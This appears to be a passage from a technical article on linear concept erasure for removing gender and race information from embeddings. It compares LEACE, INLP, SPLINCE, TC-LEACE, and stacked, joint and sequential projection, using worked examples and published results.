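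LEACE first *whitens* the data, which means rescaling it so that it varies equally in all directions and its coordinates are uncorrelated. It then projects out the direction that covaries with the attribute, and finally reverses the whitening. For two groups this simplifies. If δ is the difference between the group means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings (assumed to be invertible), then

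Mean Projection: x − [δᵀx / δᵀδ] δ

LEACE: x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

Both methods subtract a multiple of δ from each embedding. In computing that multiple, only LEACE accounts for how the coordinates vary together.

In the example, the first number is unrelated to gender but partly predicts the second. Mean Projection discards the second number. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first, which keeps the part of the second number that gender does not explain.

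| | Women | Men | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (−1, 0) | (1, 0), (−1, −2) | 0 |
| Mean Projection | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 3 |
| LEACE | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 |

The difference between LEACE and INLP in the number of dimensions removed is larger for attributes with many values. When Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

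Using LEACE to remove gender from BERT's embeddings of biographies lowered accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%, and reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the new embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. LEACE's guarantee does not rule this out, because it applies to all the biographies together, while the gap is measured within each profession.

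### What equal means guarantee

The guarantee is called *linear guardedness*. It holds when, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. (A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and the usual ones in linear and logistic regression are convex.) Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to all groups having the same mean embedding. With a convex loss, a predictor's average penalty within a group is at least the penalty for giving everyone in the group the group's average score. If all groups have the same mean embedding, a linear predictor gives them the same average score, so predicting that score for everyone does at least as well.

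An embedding can still reveal gender after erasure has made the group means equal. Suppose erasure leaves one number per person, with two women at −3 and 3 and two men at −1 and 1. Both means are 0, so logistic regression can do no better than giving everyone the same probability of being a woman. But the rule "above 2 means woman" classifies three of the four people correctly. An employer who hired everyone above 2 would hire half of the women and none of the men, so equal means do not ensure demographic parity. A nonlinear rule that uses distance from zero identifies everyone's gender.

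The leak arises because the women's embeddings are more spread out than the men's. Kleindessner and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, no predictor can recover the attribute from embeddings with equal group means if each group follows a normal distribution with the same covariance. Equal means don't guarantee this when those conditions fail.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information remains in practice after erasure. They applied LEACE to embeddings that four image models produced from celebrity photographs, testing 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They used AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

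| Predictor of the erased attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new data | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, on new data | 0.863–0.903 |

The result in the first row holds by construction, so reporting it alone doesn't test anything. The second row exceeds 0.5 because LEACE estimates the means from a sample. The squared error of those estimates grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of people in the sample, so small samples are a problem for long embeddings. The third row shows that most of the information about the attribute remained available to a predictor able to use it.

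Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that even linear classifiers can leak an attribute if they choose between more than two options. For example, women might cluster in the top right and bottom left quadrants of a plane, and men in the other two. Women and men then have the same mean, but if a classifier assigns a different profession to each quadrant, the predicted profession reveals the person's gender. The hiring example has the same pattern, with cells in place of quadrants. For classifiers with two options, the paper proves that the predictions cannot leak the attribute, but it assumes that no linear rule with a cut-off can predict the attribute. Equal means do not guarantee this, as the rule "above 2 means woman" shows.

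Nonlinear erasure has so far been unreliable, because methods fitted against one kind of nonlinear predictor have not worked well against others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking all nonlinear predictors without destroying useful content requires knowing in detail how the data arose.

### Keeping the information a task needs

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much information an embedding can keep if no predictor can recover the attribute from it. It assumes a finite set of possible embeddings, none of which occurs in more than one group. The limit is H(X | A), the information in the embedding X that the attribute A does not account for. In the example with four people, the four positions hold two bits and gender accounts for one, so one bit can remain. Mean Projection and LEACE both keep that bit, while INLP keeps no information.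 For two equally common groups, reaching the limit means losing at most one bit, however long the embedding is, but for some data no method can reach it.

A bit count weights all information equally, but a user may care mostly about one task. LEACE makes a small change on average but does not account for which directions the task needs. If most nurses in a dataset are women, the directions for "nurse" and "woman" overlap, so erasing one damages the other.

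*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE (originally SPLICE), a projection that reduces the embeddings' covariance with the attribute to zero while leaving their covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the projections that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE is the one that changes the embeddings least. Such a projection exists as long as the two covariances do not point in the same direction.

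Suppose only the woman at (1, 2) in the example is a nurse. The covariance between the embedding and being a nurse is then (¼, ½). SPLINCE preserves this covariance by replacing the second number with twice the first. The nurse stays at (1, 2), but the man at (1, 0) moves to the same point. The mean squared change is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

Mean Projection replaces the second number with zero, LEACE with a copy of the first, and SPLINCE with double the first, so in each case the first number is all the information that remains. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after any of the three. SPLINCE can therefore make a difference only when the refitting includes such a penalty or when nobody refits the classifier, which is common with large language models.

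In one test, language models completed sentences about people in various professions. A stereotype score measured how male each profession seems, and a factual score measured the gender the word itself implies, as "waitress" implies a woman. For Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" as follows.

| | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 3.59 | 15.71 |
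| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

A value of 1 would mean no effect. Both methods largely removed the stereotype, but SPLINCE also made the model rely on the factual score much more than before, instead of preserving its original effect. In Llama 3 8B, however, the factual effect fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and to 7.68 with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues say they lack a theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE, and that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

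A different approach is to separate the attribute from the task before erasing it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, train a transformation to do this and then apply existing erasure methods. Accuracy for the worst-off combination of task label and attribute rose by an average of 21.89 points, while leakage stayed about the same.

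### Equal overall, unequal within groups

Some of the conflict between erasure and the task is unavoidable. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses, but 20% of the men. A score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender, averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, so the score must either stop distinguishing nurses from others or treat men and women in the same profession differently. He et al. prove that this holds for every linear score whenever the task and the attribute are associated, so it applies to SPLINCE too.

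One experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. LEACE reduced a linear model's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

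The alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnosis without requiring them to be equal overall. The linear model's AUROC recovered to 0.865, and the attacker did about as well as before (0.767). On the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were weakly associated, the average benefit was small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

*Null It Out* had already warned that a dataset can be guarded for gender as a whole while gender remains recoverable among nurses. He and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the attribute and the subgroups are unrelated, and their proof also applies when the subgroups are races instead of diagnoses. After LEACE gives women and men the same mean embedding, Black women and Black men can still have different means.

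## Stacked and joint projection: which directions each removes

A projection that treats several attributes at once needs each person's group membership, usually given as a set of *indicator columns*. Each column represents one group and has one entry per person, 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The projection removes every direction in which the embeddings covary with any of the columns. Stacked and joint projection use the same algorithm and differ only in their columns.

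Kleindessner and colleagues extend fair PCA to several attributes by placing the columns of all the attributes side by side. If gender has two values and race has three, this gives five columns (woman, man, Asian, Black, white), and a Black woman has a 1 in two of them. Joint projection uses six columns, one for each combination of gender and race, and she has a 1 only in the column for Black women. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses joint projection in a text-to-image system.

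### Counting the directions

Five columns do not cost five directions. Fair PCA first subtracts each column's average. After that, the columns of a single attribute always add up to zero, because everyone belongs to exactly one of its groups, so the last column repeats what the others already contain. An attribute with K values therefore costs at most K − 1 directions. For two attributes with K₁ and K₂ values, stacking removes at most (K₁ − 1) + (K₂ − 1) directions. Joint projection treats the K₁K₂ cells as the values of a single attribute and removes at most K₁K₂ − 1. The difference is

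(K₁K₂ − 1) − (K₁ − 1) − (K₂ − 1) = (K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1),

and these extra directions belong to the interaction between the attributes.

| Attributes | Stacked, at most | Joint, at most | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 values | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 × 3 values | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Four with 2 values | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Ten with 2 values | 10 | 1,023 | 1,013 |

With four attributes, six of the 11 interaction directions are for pairs of attributes, four are for sets of three and one is for all four together. A possible compromise is to cross the attributes only in pairs and stack the resulting columns, which removes at most 10 directions for four attributes and at most 55 for ten. This would equalise Black women with Black men, white women and white men, but could miss something specific to older Black women.

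The counts are upper limits. If the mean for Asian people lay exactly halfway between the means for Black and white people, the three means would fall on one line, and projection would remove one direction for race instead of two. Means estimated from a sample almost never fall exactly on a line, so the number of directions removed usually equals the limit.

Losing 5 or 15 directions is minor for a 768-dimensional embedding, but joint projection over ten binary attributes can remove up to 1,023, which could leave nothing. When data have fewer dimensions, fewer attributes are enough to do this. Census records in one of the datasets that Kleindessner and colleagues use have 97 features, and seven binary attributes have 127 possible joint directions, compared with 7 for stacking.

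The choice of erasure method does not change the count. *LEACE* proves that a linear map equalises the group means exactly when it sends to zero every direction in which the embeddings covary with the columns. Mean Projection and LEACE must therefore give up the same directions, and they differ only in how they adjust the rest. (Fair PCA may give up more, because it also shortens the embedding.)

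### A worked example

Suppose four cells are equally large and an embedding has three numbers per person. The cell means are as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Black | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |

The first number follows gender and the second follows race. The third is the product of the other two, so it is pure interaction.

Stacking uses the marginal means. The mean for men is the average of (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), which is (1, 0, 0), and the mean for women is (−1, 0, 0). The mean for white people is (0, 1, 0), and the mean for Black people is (0, −1, 0). The differences are (2, 0, 0) for gender and (0, 2, 0) for race, so stacking removes the first two numbers and keeps the third. That number is still 1 for white men and Black women and −1 for white women and Black men. If everyone is at their cell's mean, an employer who hires all applicants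 with a positive score hires every white man and Black woman and nobody else, as in the hiring example.

Treating each attribute more strictly would not help. Half of the men are now at 1 and half at −1, and the same is true of women, white people and Black people. The marginal groups have identical distributions as well as identical means, so even a nonlinear predictor cannot tell men from women using the remaining number alone. Kleindessner and colleagues' variant of fair PCA, which also tries to equalise the groups' covariances, would not help because the marginal covariances are already equal. But anyone who also knows a person's race can determine their gender from the remaining number without error.

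Joint projection removes every direction in which the cell means differ. The mean for white men differs from the mean for white women by (2, 0, 2), for Black men by (0, 2, 2) and for Black women by (2, 2, 0). These differences span all three dimensions, so joint projection removes the third number as well as the first two. In a 768-dimensional embedding, 765 dimensions would remain.

The third number may also contain useful information. Suppose half the people in each cell have a relevant qualification. Having it adds ½ to a person's third number, and lacking it subtracts ½. Stacking then leaves these scores.

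| | Qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| White men and Black women | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| White women and Black men | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A linear model that uses this score to find qualified people will rank an unqualified white man above a qualified white woman. Joint projection prevents this by deleting the score, which also removes the information about qualification it contains. LEACE can recover some of that information if other parts of the embedding also reflect qualification, but anything found only in the deleted direction is lost.

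For exact projections, joint projection removes everything that stacking removes and usually more, so it can't preserve more of the embeddings' variance when both keep the same number of dimensions. This conflicts with Fu and colleagues' argument that stacking damages the content of images by forcing the embedding to be orthogonal to each group's direction, and that crossing the attributes avoids this. They measured better gender balance with crossing, which is consistent with joint projection removing more, but any gain in image quality would need another explanation, such as the random noise they add to the embeddings.

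### Why the implication runs one way

A marginal group's mean, like its rate, is a weighted average over its cells. If all cells have the same mean, then so do all marginal groups and any other groups made by merging cells.

The reverse does not hold, because differences between cells can cancel out in group averages. In the example, men average 0 on the third number only because white men at 1 balance Black men at −1. This balance also depends on the cells' sizes. Suppose someone fits stacked projection on the four equal cells and then applies it to these 800 people.

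| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 300 | 200 |
| Black | 100 | 200 |

Three quarters of the men are now white, so their average on the third number is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. The women's average is still 0. A gender gap has returned although nobody's embedding has changed. Joint projection avoids this weakness because when all the cell means are equal, the marginal means are equal too, whatever the mix. The weakness matters when the people used for fitting differ from those the system later serves. For instance, Fu and colleagues fit their projection on a small set of written prompts in which most of the people are men.

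Refitting stacked projection on the 800 people restores equal marginal means but does not remove the interaction. Men are more often white, so the gender difference includes some of the effects of race and of the interaction, and becomes (2, 0.5, 0.5). The race difference shifts similarly, to about (0.53, 2, −0.13). Scores along the one direction at right angles to both are (−2 × the first number) + the second number + (7 × the third number). The cells have the following means on this scale.

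| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Black | −10 | 8 | 2 |
| Both races | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every marginal group averages exactly 2, as stacking guarantees, but the four cells all have different averages. Black men, the smallest cell, are furthest from 2.

### When the two methods coincide

Joint projection removes nothing that stacking doesn't if the cell means are *additive*, meaning that each one is the overall mean plus a fixed shift for gender and a fixed shift for race. Any difference between two cells is then made up of gender and race shifts, and stacking already removes both. This holds whatever the sizes of the cells.

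*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) shows that a set of vectors for all combinations of some attributes is additive exactly when the difference between two of them does not depend on the values they share. In the three-number example, the difference between men and women is (2, 0, 2) among white people and (2, 0, −2) among Black people, so the means are not additive. If the third number were 0 for everyone, both differences would be (2, 0, 0) and the means would be additive. The paper also proves that an additive set spans at most 1 + (K₁ − 1) + (K₂ − 1) dimensions. The 1 is for the set's overall position, and the rest match the count for stacking.

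Trager and colleagues also show how to find the additive set closest to any given vectors, which gives a way to measure the interaction. With equal weights, the steps for Black women are:

1. Start from the overall mean, which is (0, 0, 0).
2. Add the amount by which women differ from it, (−1, 0, 0), and the amount by which Black people do, (0, −1, 0). The result, (−1, −1, 0), is the additive prediction.
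3. Subtract the prediction from the actual mean, (−1, −1, 1). The remainder, (0, 0, 1), is the interaction.

Stacked and joint projection remove the same directions when the group means are additive, but they can also do so when the means are not additive. An interaction remains after stacking only if part of it lies outside the span of the gender and race directions. For example, a two-dimensional embedding could have white men at (1, 1), white women at (−1, 1), Black men at (1, −1) and Black women at (−3, −3). Additive means would put Black women at (−1, −1), so the interaction is large. If the four groups are the same size, the gender difference is (3, 1) and the race difference is (1, 3). These span both dimensions, so stacking removes the interaction too.

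The evidence on whether real embeddings are additive is indirect. Trager and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same embedding space. They found that its embeddings of composite phrases, such as a colour with an object, are often close to additive. In theory, additivity is exact only if the model treats the attributes as independent once it has seen the image. Phrases with a meaning of their own, such as the paper's example "green house", break the pattern. A user of stacking would need to know whether "Black woman" is such a phrase for a given model.

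Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted cut-out objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 images. They compared each image's embedding with the sum of the separate embeddings of its object and background, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average similarity was 0.79 to 0.82 for CLIP, 0.90 to 0.91 for the similar model SigLIP 2, and 0.63 to 0.75 for image models trained on labelled pictures. These scores probably make the embeddings look more additive than they are. As the paper notes, natural images occupy a narrow cone of the embedding space, so even unrelated images have fairly similar embeddings. Objects and backgrounds are also very different from gender and race. And a small interaction can still identify a cell reliably if people within the cell vary little in that direction. Computing the interaction for the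 groups and embedding in question is safer than relying on a general finding that embeddings are nearly additive.

### Adding overlapping groups to the cells

Adding columns for larger groups, such as women or Black people, does not change which directions joint projection removes. With two races, the column for women is the sum of the columns for white women and Black women. A direction that has zero covariance with both columns also has zero covariance with their sum, so the new column adds no constraint. For four attributes with two values each, the 80 gerrymandering groups give the same 15 directions as the 16 cells.

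This holds only if the projection is exact. Fu and colleagues instead write fair PCA with a penalty, where a parameter λ sets how heavily the remaining group differences count against the variance kept. Adding a column for women then counts the gender difference a second time, so the method would put more weight on gender and relatively less on the interaction. The same applies to any method that sums a separate penalty for each group.

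### Erasing an attribute overall but not within groups

After stacking, gender was unreadable in the whole population but perfectly readable within each race. He et al. study the general version of this problem. Their second label is a task label that must stay readable, such as a diagnosis, but part of their result holds whatever the label represents.

The paper splits the overall difference between two groups into the difference among people with the same value of the second label, averaged over that label's values, and a remainder that arises because the label is more common in one group. LEACE removes only the overall direction, and the paper proves that this eliminates the difference within a label value only if that difference is parallel to the overall one.

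This fails in the three-number example, where race and gender are independent. The gender difference is (2, 0, 2) among white people and (2, 0, −2) among Black people, so the overall difference is (2, 0, 0). LEACE removes that direction, which leaves a difference of (0, 0, 2) among white people and (0, 0, −2) among Black people. Whenever the differences within the two label values point along different lines, at most one of them can be parallel to the overall direction, so at least one is not fully removed.

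When the labels are associated, the theorem behind the earlier example of nurses also applies, so a linear score must either stop distinguishing the task's values or treat the attribute groups differently within them. Suppose a score averages g₁ for sick people and g₀ for healthy people, regardless of the attribute. If a share π₁ of one group and π₀ of the other is sick, the groups' average scores differ by (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀). Guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀ whenever the shares differ. He et al. prove a similar result for erasure that also blocks nonlinear predictors, so stronger erasure does not resolve the conflict.

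#### The celebrity photographs

For the test on celebrity photographs, He and colleagues chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance and kept the 85 with at least 100 images of every combination in each test set. The association within a pair, measured as |π₁ − π₀|, ranged from 0 to 0.684. After LEACE erased one attribute, an attacker who knew the other could detect the erased one with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the image model. The attacker kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over guessing that the original embeddings gave.

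Those figures are less relevant to stacking than they look, because most of the leak is nonlinear. Neural networks recovered the attribute about equally well without the second label, so LEACE would have left it exposed even if nothing differed between that label's values. The linear attackers' results are more informative. Given the second label, a linear attacker reached 0.579 on CLIP's embeddings, and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of pairs. Without the label, linear attackers averaged no more than 0.554 on any model's embeddings.

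That gap is modest, but this attacker could not have detected a pure interaction because it had to use the same direction for both values of the second label. In the three-number example, a direction that ranks white men above white women also ranks Black women above Black men. The attacker would rank every white man-woman pair correctly and every Black man-woman pair incorrectly, for an average AUROC of 0.5. A separate linear attacker fitted within each race would predict gender perfectly.

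#### The chest X-rays

After LEACE, the chest X-ray embeddings would have passed one common check despite still leaking information about the chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The best attacker with access to the embeddings alone detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, while someone who knew only whether the patient had a collapsed lung could reach 0.886. An auditor comparing these numbers might wrongly conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

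To rule out sampling error as the cause, He and colleagues repeated the test with the erasers fitted on the same embeddings that were released. After LEACE, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis reached an AUROC of 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. After TC-LEACE, which equalises the means within each diagnosis, the figures were 0.502 and 0.483, consistent with guessing. So part of the leak comes from erasing the wrong direction. That part is much smaller than the nonlinear leak, which neither method stops.

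LEACE worsened diagnosis mainly for one kind of patient. The table gives a linear model's AUROC for distinguishing images with a collapsed lung from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Collapsed lung without tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

Patients with a tube usually have a collapsed lung. To give patients with and without tubes the same average score, LEACE must lower the scores of those with tubes, including those who are ill. If LEACE erased race instead, and the disease were more common among Black patients, it would likewise make the disease harder to detect in them. He et al. therefore warn that erasing race or sex from medical embeddings may suppress real differences in how common a disease is.

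TC-LEACE avoids this by running LEACE on two columns, one for each diagnosis. Each column records the attribute for patients with that diagnosis and is 0 for everyone else. This produces a single fixed map that removes at most two directions and needs no labels for new images. Because it removes an additional direction, TC-LEACE reduced task performance very slightly more than LEACE did among the third of celebrity pairs with the weakest association. Among the third with the strongest association, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that came from comparing people who differ in the hidden attribute.

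An older alternative to projection subtracts the attribute's average effect from each person's embedding, which requires knowing everyone's attribute. In the X-ray test, this made the tube easier to detect within diagnosis groups, raising a neural network's AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unmodified embeddings. Part of the average effect was due to the diagnosis, so the method subtracted too much and created a new difference between patients with and without tubes. Subtracting marginal means for race and gender carries the same risk when the two are associated.

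### What carries over to two protected attributes

The result about directions applies equally when the second label is race. The table compares four treatments of the three-number example.

| Treatment | Numbers removed | What remains readable |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE for gender | First | Race, and gender within each race |
| Stacked projection | First and second | Gender if race is known, and race if gender is known |
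| TC-LEACE for gender within each race | First and third | Race |
| Joint projection | All three | Neither |

Stacking and TC-LEACE each remove two directions, but only stacking removes the race direction and only TC-LEACE removes the interaction direction. Joint projection removes every direction that either method removes.

The conflict in the theorem arises only if the second label has to stay readable, because the theorem rules out scores that still distinguish that label's values. The theorem is therefore no argument against joint projection when the aim is to hide both protected attributes, such as race and gender, since losing the ability to tell races apart is then part of the purpose. Joint projection gives women and men the same mean overall and within each race, however strongly the attributes are associated.

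Sometimes one protected attribute should be kept. If a user asks an image generator for a Black doctor, the embedding has to keep race even if the doctor's gender should be left open. Among the 800 people above, 50% of the women and 25% of the men are Black. Any score that tracks race equally well for both genders will therefore have different averages for women and men, so the averages can't be equal both overall and within each race. TC-LEACE makes them equal within each race but not overall. That seems the better choice here, since the remaining gap only reflects the racial mix of women and men in the data. An employer who has to select men and women at equal rates might choose overall equality instead.

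Even when both protected attributes should be removed, the conflict returns if the task that must stay readable is associated with the cells. The same approach still works in principle, but equalising six cells separately within each of two diagnoses would remove up to 2 × 5 = 10 directions, compared with 5 for plain joint projection. For users who care only about equal true positive rates, Kleindessner and colleagues suggest fitting fair PCA only on the people who deserve a favourable decision. With six cells, this removes at most 5 directions, but it guarantees nothing about everyone else. Splitting by task also leaves less data in each group. Even with only four combinations in the X-ray study, the rarest (a tube without a collapsed lung) had 170 of the 19,237 images.

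## Sequential projection and the effect of order

Sequential debiasing, which treats one attribute after another, can mean two procedures. In *re-estimated* projection, the user removes the gender direction, recomputes the race direction from the changed embeddings, and then removes that. In *fixed-direction* projection, the user computes both directions from the original embeddings and removes them in turn. The code for the two looks almost the same, but only re-estimated projection equalises the marginal groups of both attributes.

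### A worked example

Suppose an embedding represents each person with two numbers. The mean for women differs from the mean for men by (1, 0), and the mean for white people differs from the mean for Black people by (0.6, 0.8). Both differences have length 1, so the cosine between them, c, is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Removing gender deletes the first number, so the race difference shrinks to (0, 0.8). Re-estimated projection uses this new difference as the race direction and removes it. Fixed-direction projection removes only the component along the original direction, (0.6, 0.8). That component has length 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the race pass subtracts 0.64 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.384, 0.512) and leaves a race difference of (−0.384, 0.288).

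| | Gender difference | Race difference | Length of race difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| After the gender pass | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| After the race pass, re-estimated | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| After the race pass, fixed direction | (0, 0) | (−0.384, 0.288) | 0.48 |

When gender is projected out first, nearly half of the race difference remains, even though the race pass comes last. The gender means stay equal because every later step applies the same linear map to everyone, and a linear map cannot separate equal means. If race goes first, the race means end up equal and 0.48 of the gender difference remains.

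### Why re-estimated projection equals stacking

Let u be the gender difference and v the race difference, each scaled to length 1. Removing u turns v into v − cu, where c = u · v, and re-estimated projection then removes v − cu. Any combination of u and v is also a combination of u and v − cu, so the two passes remove the plane that contains u and v. Stacked projection removes the same plane, as do the two passes in reverse order, which remove v and then u − cv.

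The argument extends to attributes with more values and to longer sequences. Each pass removes whatever part of the new attribute's directions earlier passes have left, so together the passes always remove the span of all the directions. The argument also applies to LEACE if every pass uses the same people. In whitened coordinates LEACE is an orthogonal projection, and the data that remain after one pass are still white, so the next pass needs no new rescaling.

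### Why fixed directions leave a residual

The gender pass shortens the race difference from 1 to √(1 − c²), the length of v − cu. The race pass then removes the part of it that lies along v:

(v − cu) − (1 − c²)v = c(cv − u).

The vector cv − u has length √(1 − c²), so the race difference that remains has length

|c| × √(1 − c²)

as a share of the original. This is 0 when the directions are at right angles, because the passes then don't interfere, and also when they coincide, because the gender pass has already removed everything. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 at a cosine of about 0.71. At c = 0.1 the residual is 0.10, and at c = 0.9 it is 0.39.

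The gender and race directions can overlap solely because of how the groups are distributed in the data. In the earlier three-number example with four equal cells, the two directions are at right angles. Among the 800 people with unequal cells, men are more likely than women to be white, and the cosine between the directions rises to 0.45. Fixed-direction projection would then leave 40% of the race difference.

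The residual of 0.48 is more serious than it looks for anyone who wants to hide race. In the worked example, a person at (x, y) ends at (−0.48y, 0.36y). The race pass has rotated the remaining component and scaled it by 0.6, but people with different values of y still end at different positions. A linear classifier refitted without a penalty on large weights could therefore predict race exactly as well as if the race pass had never happened. In general, the pass shrinks one direction by a factor of |c| and removes it only if c is 0.

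A common test would miss this. After the race pass, no embedding has a component along v, so an auditor who checks for race only along its original direction would conclude that it is gone. The same auditor would find that embeddings again have a component along the original gender direction, equal to −0.48y, and might conclude that gender bias has returned. But women and men still have equal means, and this component carries information about race.

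Each repetition of both passes with the same fixed directions multiplies the residual by c², so for c = 0.6 it falls from 0.48 to 0.17 and then to 0.06. It is simpler to collect all the directions and project once onto the space orthogonal to them, which turns fixed-direction projection into stacking. Ravfogel and colleagues project once in their implementation of INLP, mainly to avoid the numerical errors that build up when many projection matrices are multiplied.

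Neither version of sequential projection targets the interaction between gender and race. In the three-number example with equal cells, both versions delete the first two numbers and leave the third.

### Where order comes back in

Some experiments with re-estimated projection show an effect of order, even though they should show none if the method gives the same result in any order. The effect appears because practical methods differ from exact projection of mean differences in several ways.

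The directions can instead come from classifiers, as in INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain that a support vector machine, the type used in the original INLP experiments, finds the widest gap between two groups. Its direction therefore depends on the people at the edges of the groups, whereas a difference between means depends on everyone. After a projection, the new mean difference is the old one with the same projection applied. A retrained classifier's direction has no such simple relation to the previous one, because different people may now be at the edges.

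INLP avoids the residual that fixed directions leave. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each retrained classifier's direction is orthogonal to the directions already removed. This is because the classifier's weights start at zero and training repeatedly adds multiples of the embeddings, which no longer have any component along a removed direction. The proof concerns a single attribute, but it still holds if the labels change from gender to race between rounds. A race pass therefore can't make gender readable to a linear classifier again. Order can still change which other directions INLP removes.

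In a set of biographies, the words closest to the first gender direction INLP found were mostly pronouns. Later directions had "Vietnam" and "Ecuador" among the nearest words on the female side, or "Toulouse" and "Aviv" on the male side. Ravfogel and colleagues could not tell whether these reflected noise or real differences between men's and women's biographies. In either case, a gender pass that removes such directions could also remove some information about ethnicity before the race pass begins.

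Removing only the strongest components of each attribute can make order matter even with exact means. Suppose three equally large racial groups have means of (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, −2), gender affects only the first number, and a user removes one direction per attribute. If race goes first, its strongest direction is the first number. Removing it also removes the gender difference, which leaves nothing for the gender pass to remove, and the racial groups still differ on the second number (1, 1 and −2). If gender goes first, the first number is removed, the second becomes the strongest direction for race, and removing that leaves no difference in means for either attribute.

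Methods that shorten the embedding at each pass can lose different amounts of useful content. Suppose four uncorrelated numbers have variances of 10, 1, 3 and 2. The first reflects gender, the second reflects race, and the other two are useful for a task. Fair PCA keeps at most two numbers per pass. With gender first, it deletes the first number and keeps the two useful ones, which also drops race. With race first, it keeps the gender number, because that varies most, and only one useful number. The gender pass then deletes the gender number and leaves just one. Bias is gone in both cases, but one order keeps twice as many useful numbers. (Fu and colleagues raise repeated reconstruction loss as an objection to sequential fair PCA for images.)

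Many word-embedding methods also rescale every embedding to length 1 after a projection. This can make equal group means unequal, because rescaling divides each embedding by its own length. Suppose the gender pass leaves two women at 3 and −1 and two men both at 1, so both groups have a mean of 1. Rescaling moves the women to 1 and −1 and leaves the men at 1, so the means become 0 and 1, and the groups differ again before the race pass starts.

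### Word embeddings and JoSEC

The main experiments on order date from 2022 and use static word embeddings, in which each word has the same list of numbers in every context. Before then, few studies of these embeddings had treated several attributes together. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) observes that most methods in a more recent line of work, which removes stereotypes about people's warmth and competence, still deal with single identities.

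In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022), Cheng, Kim and Liu trained embeddings on about 56 million Reddit sentences and tried to reduce gender, racial and religious bias. All their methods build on *hard debiasing*, which works in three steps.

1. Take sets of words that differ in the attribute, such as "he" and "she", subtract each set's mean from its words, and find the strongest directions in what remains.
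2. Remove those directions from words that should be neutral, such as "doctor", and rescale the words to length 1.
3. Move the words that define the attribute so that, for instance, "man" and "woman" are equally far from the neutral words.

After the third step of hard debiasing, "man" and "woman" still differ along the gender direction, so the method does not apply a single linear map to every word. It also involves rescaling and uses a limited number of components, so the equivalence with stacking does not hold.

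The researchers measured bias by the average cosine distance between words for social groups, such as "Muslim", and stereotypes, such as "terrorist". They treated a higher distance as less bias. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so it is 1 for words whose vectors are at right angles. In the table, SUM and MEAN are simple baselines that add or average the bias directions of the three attributes, and JoSEC is the method the paper proposes.

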